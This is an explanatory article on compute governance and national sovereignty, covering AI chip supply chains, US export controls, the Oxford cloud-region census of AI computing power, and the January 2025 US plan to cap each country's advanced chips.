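# National sovereignty and the AI divide in international compute governance

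## Computing power, its verification and national sovereignty

Compute governance is the practice of influencing how companies and states develop and use artificial intelligence by controlling or monitoring access to compute. Compute means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips and data centres that supply it. Advocates of compute governance worry about AI that helps people make biological weapons, run mass surveillance or spread propaganda on a large scale, and about systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Governments already practise it by subsidising domestic data centres and refusing some foreign buyers the best chips. Researchers have proposed going further, with international chip registers, inspections and limits built into the hardware. These measures affect national sovereignty because the power to supply, monitor or disable the chips in one state often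 lies in another.

### Chips, training runs and units

An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI work. It performs thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very fast. This suits neural networks, which multiply data by a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and add up the results. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers designed to draw images on screens. Researchers applied GPUs to neural networks around 2010.

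Developers train a model by passing text or images through the network, measuring the error in its predictions, adjusting the weights to reduce that error, and repeating this over an enormous body of data. Running the finished model, called inference, produces predictions without changing the weights. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but users ask a great many questions. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cited company estimates that inference took between 60 and 90 per cent of AI computing. The difference between training and inference matters to regulators because large training runs have mostly happened at a few very big sites, whereas a small operator can run a copy of a model on relatively few chips.

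A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and laws use that total as a threshold for regulation. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until it was revoked in January 2025.

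Stocks of chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, that would have the same computing power. A simple count of chips is not enough because old and new chips can differ greatly in power. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. A cluster of 20,000, a size that Amazon announced in 2023, performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ per second and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in five million seconds, or 58 days. Real clusters lose half their peak speed or more while chips wait for one another, so four or five months is more realistic. The unit is rough because it does not account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, so two countries with equal totals may differ a good deal in what they can train.

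### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but other companies manufacture it. Nvidia held more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Its *2026 Annual Report* lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as makers of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the finest circuits in 2020. It prints them with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the memory. After the processor and memory are packaged together, contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, assemble and test the finished products.

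Those 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, which AI clusters now commonly exceed, and points out that a site without enough power or cooling cannot use the chips it has. (Cruzes works for Ciena, which sells network equipment, but wrote in a personal capacity.) Most AI developers don't own such a site and instead rent time on chips from cloud companies. The American firms Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business outside China.

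Each bottleneck in the computing hardware supply chain gives leverage to the state whose law binds the company there. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from think tanks in Washington and Brussels, lists six jurisdictions that matter in computing hardware and leaves out nearly two hundred states. The six are the United States for design, Taiwan for advanced manufacture, South Korea for memory and packaging, the Netherlands and Japan for equipment, and China for older generations of chip.

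The United States has used its position most, through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send specified goods to specified places or users. By Nvidia's account, Washington began requiring licences to send the H100 chip to China in August 2022. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another listed country. Nvidia also reports that in February 2026 Washington licensed small shipments of a later chip, the H200, to particular Chinese customers, on condition that the chips first pass an inspection in the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff. An H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer must therefore travel through the United States. Such a rule is extraterritorial because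 it binds goods and conduct outside the territory of the state that made it.

China also has leverage. It refines most of the world's supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, and when Nvidia filed its report, the company did not know whether Beijing would allow the H200s into the country. States with no role in the chip supply chain have little leverage with which to respond.

### Why compute looks governable, and the doubts

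The standard case for governing AI through its hardware dates from February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, compared compute with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone with a copy can make another. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips, however, are physical objects, and the group highlighted four of their properties.

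Compute is detectable because a large cluster fills an industrial building, costs up to several billion dollars and uses as much power as a town. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up what each can do. Its supply is also concentrated in the way just described, so a rule that binds a handful of companies covers nearly every advanced chip. The group concluded that these properties might let a government see who is building powerful AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules against those who build it recklessly. They conceded that an operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal what its chips are computing. They did not all agree on which policies, if any, would be desirable.

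The most familiar objection to governing AI through computing power is that algorithms keep improving. Each year developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold covers less of what its drafters meant it to cover. Ansari lists several ways around a threshold. A company can train a large model above it, never release that model, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below, a technique called distillation. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model, typically takes under 1 per cent of the original computation. Letting a model compute for longer on each question also raises its ability, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that computation. These are strong objections to FLOP thresholds but weaker objections to controlling the chips themselves, because whoever holds the most chips can use the same efficient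 algorithms on a larger scale. Greater efficiency mainly shortens the time for which anyone can keep a particular ability from others.

Distributed training threatens detectability more directly. If a developer can spread one run over many small sites, there is no conspicuous building to find. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (another word for weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. A developer could also split a run between cloud companies. In one calculation from the research institute RAND, the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could have been divided into 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Ten billion parameters is small beside the leading models, and the research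 Ansari draws on leaves open whether distributed training can keep pace with them. Even if it does, developers still have to obtain the chips, so excludability and concentrated supply would outlast detectability. China's long effort to make advanced chips at home, however, threatens the concentration of supply.

Verification is how one party establishes whether another is keeping to a rule. Methods include reading a site's electricity meter, checking a chip's location remotely, and building a counter into the chip. Ansari rated twenty such mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

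### Three meanings of sovereignty

Sovereignty traditionally means a state's supreme authority within its own borders. In debates about AI, people use the word for at least three things, and a country can have one without the others.

One form of sovereignty is legal authority over territory. A government can legislate for the data centres on its soil, tax them and send in the police. But international law also lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, so a single data centre often falls under two governments' laws. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 per cent of them by number and 48 per cent by investment value. The data stop in 2024 and investment is a rough measure of computing power, but the gap between the two percentages suggests that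 American firms tend to run the larger sites.

Practical control is a different matter. A state has it to the extent that it can decide how the compute it depends on is used, and can go on using it when a foreign government or supplier would rather it stopped. The usual name for this ability is compute sovereignty. It comes in degrees, and nobody has all of it: Tanner and colleagues conclude that independence at every layer, from minerals to applications, is out of reach for almost any country. (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC are donors to the Brookings Institution, one of the report's two publishers, and all four do well out of interdependence. The supply chain bears the conclusion out all the same.)

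The United Arab Emirates has legal authority but not much practical control. Under a 2024 partnership that Tanner and colleagues describe, G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the state, owns the physical infrastructure, which is subject to Emirati law. Microsoft, an American company, has operational control and takes on compliance duties under an agreement between governments. Since October 2023, the supply of further advanced Nvidia chips has also depended on American licences. The Emirates accepted these terms in exchange for more computing power than it could otherwise have had, which is a reason not to treat every loss of control as a harm.

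The last meaning of sovereignty is equal standing in making rules. The United Nations Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members, and a government may object to a rule simply because others wrote it, even if the rule barely affects its supply of chips. France, a rich country with its own AI industry, objected to the 2023 US executive order partly on such grounds. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) quotes the French AI commission's complaint that the order's provisions would "contribute to reinforcing American dominance".

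*Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh 2026) borrows the political scientist Stephen Krasner's example of the nineteenth-century Ottoman rulers, who held full legal title to their lands while foreign creditors ran their customs revenue. Huynh's modern example is Malaysia, which hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres. If either Washington or Beijing threatens to cut access, Malaysia can turn to the other, but data on its soil is exposed to the laws of both. A government that says it is gaining sovereignty may well be giving some up at the same time.

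### Three gaps and four questions

The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, run, benefit from and set rules for AI. Its hardware part is the compute divide between states that host or control a great deal of AI compute (compute-rich) and states that have little or none (compute-poor). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) described the scale of the divide in July 2026. According to UN News (2026), the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.

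The security gap is the absence of agreed, verifiable international rules on dangerous or military uses of AI compute. Verification is weak even within national borders. Ansari found that the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them.

The sovereignty gap is the difference between a state's legal authority over compute on its territory and its practical control of that compute. The UN panel warned of something similar. According to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, the panel said a country can get its AI through foreign models and cloud services and still lose "practical control" over the AI's standards, its safeguards and how well it suits local needs.

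Narrowing one of these gaps can widen another. If Washington could remotely switch off any smuggled chip, that would help narrow the security gap, but every honest foreign buyer would own hardware that a foreign government could turn off. Ansari thinks many states would refuse remote disablement for that reason, whatever its technical merits. If the compute-rich states sold chips freely to everyone, the compute divide might shrink, but inspectors would have many more sites to watch. A poor country that leases a data centre from a single foreign supplier narrows its compute gap but creates a sovereignty gap on its own soil.

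Proposals for governing compute make these trades in different ways, and four questions bring the differences out:

1. Who makes the rules? One legislature may write them for everybody, or a group of allies, or a treaty body in which each member has a vote. It also matters who can change them later.
2. Who can see what the chips do? The candidates include the host government, the company that runs the site, the chipmaker, a foreign agency and an international inspector.
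3. Who can cut off supply? A government can refuse a licence, a company can end a service, and with the right hardware either might disable a chip already in use. A power that several states must agree to exercise is less threatening than one that a single state holds.
4. Who ends up with capacity? A scheme could give every country an equal vote and an equal right to inspect, and still leave most of them with no chips.

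## The Oxford census of where AI computing power is

A government that wants to regulate AI through its hardware needs some of that hardware within its jurisdiction, and until recently nobody could say which governments had it. Cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site secret. In October 2024, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins published a first map in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, using information those companies give their customers. Two of the three worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and they repeated the exercise with newer data in 2025.

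### How the researchers counted

The team looked at the public cloud, meaning computing that a company rents to anyone who pays. "Public" here does not refer to government ownership. To rent an AI chip, a customer has to choose a cloud region, which is a group of linked data centres near a particular city. The provider's website lists the chips available in each region. In October 2023 the researchers checked the websites and customer pages of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and noted whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia chips in each region. They found three of the five: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100, which was then Nvidia's best.

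The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries. At least one of the chips was available in 101 of those regions, in 30 countries. Seventeen countries had A100s or H100s, which suit training large models, and the researchers called this group the Compute North. The Compute South was the 13 countries that had only V100s, which are slow for training but good enough for running a finished model. The rest of the world, which they called the Compute Desert, was well over a hundred countries with no AI chips for rent from any of the six companies.

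These groups only roughly match the usual division between Global North and Global South. India was in the Compute North, while Switzerland and Taiwan were in the Compute South. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips but had a single region offering V100s. The Compute Desert included the poorest countries, but also Norway, Belgium and the United Arab Emirates. Only nine regions offered H100s, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but most of China's relied on V100s.

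US export controls explain why Chinese regions had older chips, but not why Chilean and Swiss regions did, so the researchers asked ten people from cloud companies, policy and research. One answer was that few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, which makes it cheaper for a provider to put its best chips in a handful of very large sites. Developers elsewhere can send their training jobs to those sites and lose little in performance. Distance matters more for running a model, because a voice assistant is annoying to use if it has to wait on a server across an ocean. Providers therefore spread older chips, which are adequate for running models, more widely. The pattern could last if economies of scale are behind it, whereas it would fade if it were just the usual delay in a new product reaching distant markets.

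### The 2025 update

The second round, reported in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty") by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, added three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The sample then covered nine providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. The data are from the end of 2024. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips. These 132 were in 33 countries, 24 with chips suited to training and nine with chips suited only to running models. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

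The New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, gave the number of countries as 32. Neither article explains why the count isn't 33, but the difference is probably due to whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. The 2024 study listed Hong Kong separately from mainland China because it has a partly separate legal system and the cloud companies also list it separately. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the Oxford data, combines the two.

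The number of regions grew, but Argentina, Chile and Peru, which each had a region with V100s in 2023, were no longer on the list at the end of 2024. Brazil was then the only South American country listed, and South Africa the only African one. Cloud companies may have retired their V100s in the three countries that dropped off, or the researchers may have stopped counting such an old chip. Either way, a country can move from the Compute South to the Compute Desert even if no data center there closes.

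The update also sorted the 132 regions by the nationality of the company that runs them. American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Of the American-run regions, 63 were outside the United States, where they made up about 59 per cent of all regions. Chinese companies ran 19 regions abroad, 16 of which used Nvidia chips.

### Territory, operator and chips

Hawkins and her co-authors use these data to test sovereignty at three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A country's standing can change completely from one level to the next, as Britain's does.

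Britain does well on territory. It had six cloud regions in 2023, two of which offered A100s, so it was in the Compute North. Its position should improve. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects that by 2030 Britain will have 1.4 gigawatts of AI data centres, the third-largest national total, though the United States will have 35.3. At the second level, none of the nine cloud companies is British, so every British region in the census belongs to a foreign company. Britain also relies on a foreign company at the third level, since both the A100 and the V100 are Nvidia products. Parliament can legislate for the data centres, but the US government has legal power over Nvidia and any American company that runs them. Researchers at the University of Oxford told MPs in July 2026 that Britain hosts significant AI infrastructure but does not fully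 control enough of it to depend on in a crisis.

By the second test, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries count as sovereign. This is partly because of the sample, as the researchers concede. France and Germany do well because the list included OVHcloud and Hetzner, but it left out smaller local providers in other countries. By the third test, only the United States and China have their own chip suppliers. If a fourth level considered the nationality of the factory, the United States would depend on Taiwan.

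Which level matters most depends on what a government fears. If it fears that a foreign court will demand its citizens' records, the nationality of the cloud company matters most, and if it fears an export ban, the chips do. In a podcast with Adarsh Ranjan, Hawkins argued against treating sovereignty as something a country either has or lacks (Ranjan and Hawkins, 2025, in *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy*). Moving up a level also has drawbacks. A domestic data centre makes supply more secure, but it uses local electricity, water and land, and a country with little of these may reasonably prefer not to have one.

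### Counting sites and counting chips

The census counts a region with fifty A100s the same as a region with fifty thousand. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, worked with Oxford researchers to turn the census into a regular measurement. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives this equal counting as the method's main limitation. The researchers asked about chip numbers in their interviews, but none of the ten interviewees would give a figure. Most agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere.

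Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has since estimated where the chips themselves went, and its data support these findings. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show a good deal about where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is lower because many of its chips are less powerful.

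The choice of measure changes the ranking:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | 22% | 27% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, end of 2024 (Hawkins and colleagues) | 20% | 17% |
| The same regions, by nationality of operator (NZ Herald) | 66% | 30% |
| Computing power delivered since 2022, by destination (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% |

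Anyone who read the first row as a measure of strength would have put China ahead.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about five million H100s. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. China's share is twice as large in the customs data, and much of the difference is due to smuggled chips, which the ownership estimate leaves out. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If Google's five million are a quarter of the total, the world had about 20 million, and adding the median estimate for smuggled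 chips raises China's share to eight or nine per cent.

Electricity figures provide another check. *AI climate trajectories* found 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide in 2024, 67 per cent of it in the United States. It projects that the American share will reach 73 per cent in 2030, and that the ten largest national markets will hold 93 per cent. Chinese figures of this kind call for some caution. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on large clusters, treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China publishes so little. Even a large error in the Chinese figures would not improve the position of the countries with the least computing power. Africa and Latin America together have 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026).

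The census also leaves out private and government clusters, some of them enormous. Finland was in the Compute Desert in 2023 because its one cloud region had none of the five chips. Yet the Finnish town of Kajaani has LUMI, a supercomputer that several European governments share, with 11,912 chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The Oxford method would also miss Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest AI data centre in the world, because its owner, SpaceX, is not among the nine companies. The 2023 count also excluded TPUs, the chips that Google designs for itself. By the end of 2025 these amounted to almost four million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world total.

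The second census is also dated. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. At that rate, sales in late 2026, measured this way, are about six times what they were during the census. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted more new state-backed AI infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

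Epoch AI's figures are a better guide than the census to how much computing power a country has. The census is still useful for the narrower question of whether a university or a small company can rent a suitable chip in its own country. Epoch AI's ownership data are no help there, because they do not record where the owners put their chips.

### The rest of the supply chain

All three Oxford levels are based on finished data centres, but a country may matter to AI without having one. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, November 2026), by two University of Cambridge researchers, divides the whole supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to chip design to data-centre capacity. It records two kinds of position for each of 47 countries and territories. A country has a headquarters position if a company based there supplies an element, wherever production takes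 place. It has a territorial position if somebody mines, makes or delivers the element in its territory, whoever owns the business.

Switzerland has nine headquarters positions and one territorial position, while Vietnam has one headquarters position and four territorial ones, including assembling and testing chips for other companies. The Swiss government can regulate, tax and pressure companies whose factories are mostly abroad. Vietnam can inspect the factories on its territory or delay their shipments, but foreign owners decide whether the factories stay. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of position proves that a government controls anything. This fits the British case, where the data centres are on British soil but the decisions are largely made elsewhere.

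Their count has a flaw like the one in the Oxford census. It treats several companies that supply the same element as one position, and it would treat a single company with a world monopoly the same way. Nine positions may therefore give a country less leverage than one. ASML's lithography machines, for example, give the Netherlands more leverage than a long list of ordinary components would.

Liu and Turobov read 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references to the supply chain concerned four of its 137 elements, one of which was hosting and the rules for data. About a third of the elements got no mention. Governments evidently think much more about having data centres on their soil than about what goes into them.

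### What hosting lets a government do

Lehdonvirta and colleagues cared where the data centres were because every state has authority over its own territory, and territorial jurisdiction is the easiest kind to enforce. A government in the Compute North could therefore demand an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training begins, and so influence which systems reach the world market. A government in the Compute South could at least decide which models run in its data centres, while poor countries in the Compute Desert could do neither.

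This argument is about what governments could do, and the 2024 study has no example of a government auditing a model before training. Its closest example is Norway, a country it placed in the Compute Desert, where data-centre operators must now register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

The researchers' own account of the market also weakens the argument. If developers lose little by training in a distant region, one that dislikes a Swedish audit can rent chips in Virginia. The audit would bind only developers who can't leave, for instance because the law keeps their data in Sweden. The United States could require such audits and keep most of its customers, since it has most of the world's chips. In a country with one or two regions, the same requirement would mainly drive developers elsewhere.

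Control over which models run locally is even easier to get around. A voice assistant may need a nearby server, but a chatbot can answer from another continent, so citizens can still use a model that their government bars from its data centres. To stop them, the government would have to block the service itself, which it can do whether or not it has a data centre.

States can also regulate AI without hosting the computing power. The United States has authority over the leading developers because they are American. The European Union has a market that developers don't want to lose, and its AI Act covers models sold there wherever they were trained. Compute governance appealed to Lehdonvirta and colleagues partly because it might help states with neither advantage. But states with no AI developers and a small market are also the most likely to be in the Desert, and so the least able to use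 it.

A host country may also have to share its authority. The 2024 study left the nationality of cloud companies for later research, but noted that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American police demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Richardson and colleagues criticise the study for treating location as the only legal basis for control. They start from an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil, and add American operators' 48 per cent share of the rest. By this calculation, American law may reach about three quarters of the world's computing capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76). The figure is rough, partly because 36 per cent of the foreign investment had no identifiable operator.

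A government that hosts a data center has power over the building and can even cut off its electricity. This gives it power over AI only if developers can't get computing power elsewhere. At present that is true of the United States and perhaps of China, whose developers have trouble buying the best chips abroad.

### When renting from abroad is good enough

If a small country gains so little regulatory power from a data centre, it might do better to rent computing power abroad. The OECD lists access to foreign computing power among the reasonable strategies for a government. Renting works for training a model, though it can be expensive and inconvenient. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that is building a language model for African languages, rents from data centres outside Africa. Its staff squeeze the work into their mornings, when most American programmers are asleep and data move faster. Chinese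 companies rent abroad too. American export controls generally permitted this, subject to some checks, when Epoch AI reviewed the rules in April 2026. China's national total does not include any of that rented computing power.

Renting is a worse substitute when the law forbids the data to leave the country, or when a delay of a fraction of a second matters. It is worse still when the service can't be interrupted. A start-up that loses access in the middle of a training run loses weeks of work and some money, but a hospital that relies on a model all day would have to change how it treats patients the same day.

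In cloud computing, having a second supplier gives less protection than it should against losing the first. Three American companies had almost two thirds of the world market in 2025, the House of Lords Library reports, and the only non-American companies in the top eight were Chinese. A customer who moves from Amazon to Microsoft avoids a price rise at Amazon but is just as exposed to decisions by the US government.

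A government can try to manage that risk through diplomacy. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, Lehdonvirta described this as one of Britain's options and pointed out that the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly already keep secrets on Amazon's servers. An ally trusted with those secrets can presumably be trusted to provide a chatbot. But in July 2026 a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to technology.

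Moving the servers to Britain would not remove this danger if an American company still ran them. The US government could order the company to stop serving British customers from a site in London as easily as from one in Virginia. The British government could seize the building, but it would need people who could run the machines without the company's software and support. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments worried about this. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that such products increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

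Services that must not stop therefore need a data centre that local people own and can run themselves, instead of a foreign cloud. Its chips will probably still be American, but they will keep working if the supplier stops selling new ones. The difficulty is getting them. Kenya's president, William Ruto, attended a state dinner at the White House in 2024, but a few months later the US government left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to advanced chips.

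## The US plan of January 2025 to cap each country's chips

The list that left out Kenya was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the framework on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. It set a chip quota for most of the world, whereas earlier US controls had kept chips from particular countries. Companies never had to comply with it, because the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, but it remains the most direct attempt by one state to decide how much computing power other states may have.

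### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Brazil needed American permission. How easily a buyer could get that permission depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

Eighteen places had nearly open access: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate about how they would use them. The bureau would refuse applications by default for Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as it already did. Every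 other country got a quota. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this group at about 120 countries.

The bureau named two tests for the top group. A country's government needed measures against diversion, the passing of chips to forbidden users, and the country needed companies likely to use AI in ways that served the shared security and diplomatic aims of Washington and its partners. The bureau did not explain how any particular country had done on these tests. Ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list. Those left out included Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and the Baltic states. Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India were also left out.

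### What the cap amounted to

The plan capped each country in the middle group at 790 million units of "total processing performance" from 2025 to 2027. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. One passage in the rule's introduction describes counting by calendar year, but the regulation itself counts cumulatively from 2025, so the cap covered all three years combined. Chips that a country had bought before 2025 did not count toward it.

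In early 2025 only a few companies had clusters of that size, but it is small by 2026 standards. At the power draw given earlier for H100s, 50,000 of them need about 63 megawatts before cooling. A one-gigawatt data centre, the size of the biggest American projects in 2026, could power 800,000 H100s, or sixteen national caps. The real ratio is higher because newer chips do more computation per watt. The caps of all 120 countries added up to six million H100s, while Google alone owned five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

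The cap was also the same for every country, so Iceland could have had one H100 for every eight people, and India one for every 29,000.

### Ways past the cap

The 790 million was not a limit on everything a country could hold. It applied to ordinary licences, and the rule offered several other routes:

| Route | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million units per buyer per year | 1,700 |
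| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company per country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved universal operator | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one capped country | depends on the company |

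Under the exception, small orders needed a certificate and a notice to the bureau, but no licence. The limit applied to a whole corporate group, so a company couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Even so, the 1,700 H100s it allowed would have cost around $50 million, far more than a start-up like Qhala in Kenya could spend. The poorest countries would have run out of money and electricity long before they reached their quota, so the cap mattered to countries rich enough to reach it, such as Poland, India and the Gulf states.

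Those countries could get more chips through approved data-centre operators, whose chips did not count against the national cap. A company from almost anywhere outside the embargoed group could apply to be a national operator, but it needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. The bureau set the ceilings to keep these clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. It also made approval depend on an arrangement between the operator's government and Washington, which either government could cancel.

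Universal operators had to come from the United States or one of the eighteen favoured places. One approval let them build nearly anywhere, provided that they kept no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the top group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. A company with five million H100-equivalents could have placed 350,000 in a single country outside the top group, seven times that country's own cap. The easiest way for India to get a great deal of computing power would therefore have been to invite an American cloud company to build and own it there.

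### The conditions

In return for these larger allowances, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know where the chips were and who was using them. Operators had to account for their chips twice a year, open their records to on-site reviews and meet American government security standards. National operators also had to supply lists of their customers and show that they had a way to prove their chips had not left the country. One suggested method was to time signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a long delay may mean that a chip is farther away than it should be.

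Other conditions governed how the operator ran its business. It had to remove Chinese AI chips and certain Chinese network equipment from its supply chain, and to follow American restrictions on investing in China as if it were an American company. It could not train the most advanced models in a capped country without the bureau's permission. It also needed procedures to "prevent seizure of chips". The rule does not specify who might seize them, but a host government is the body most able to seize a data centre lawfully, so an Indian operator might have had to plan how to stop its own government from taking its chips.

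The rule also put export controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including models trained abroad on controlled chips. A Brazilian company that trained such a model in Brazil would generally have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Argentina. Unpublished weights were exempt if the model was no more capable than the best model with published weights.

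### The case for the rule

The bureau's most concrete argument was that the plan would reduce diversion. Chinese companies had been using subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips that they could not import directly. A worldwide licence requirement would show American officials where large orders were going, and a cap would limit how much could be diverted through any one country. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is thirteen times the cap, which supports this argument. Smugglers might have turned to the small-order exception, but they would have needed nearly four hundred unrelated front companies to move that much computing power in a year.

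The bureau also wanted the most advanced models trained and stored in places it trusted. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model permanently and can remove its developer's safeguards. The bureau argued that keeping the largest clusters in a small number of countries would give governments time to study the risks of each generation of models before it spread. People in capped countries could still use advanced models over the internet, because the rule put no new limits on such access. That access would have given them most of the everyday benefits of AI, but left them dependent on a company that could end the service.

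A third argument was that the US could require better security in return for access to chips. American officials can't order a Malaysian data centre to vet its staff, but they can refuse to let it have 300,000 chips until it does. An operator that accepted the conditions would get a published allowance, which is a limited form of assured access. The allowance was less certain than it looked, since the bureau set no national caps beyond 2027 and could revoke an operator's status.

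### Objections

The European Commission protested as soon as Washington announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy chips without limits. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, where goods are supposed to move freely. A French company could have bought any number of H100s for a site in Lyon, but would have needed American authorisation to put them in Warsaw. Poland is a NATO member that hosts American troops, so it was hard to see the list as a simple ranking of security risks.

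The governments of capped countries also had no part in writing the rule. The bureau issued it without consulting the public first and invited comments afterwards. Three other American departments would help review the quotas each year, but no foreign government would have a vote. This objection is about equal standing, so a more generous quota would not have answered it.

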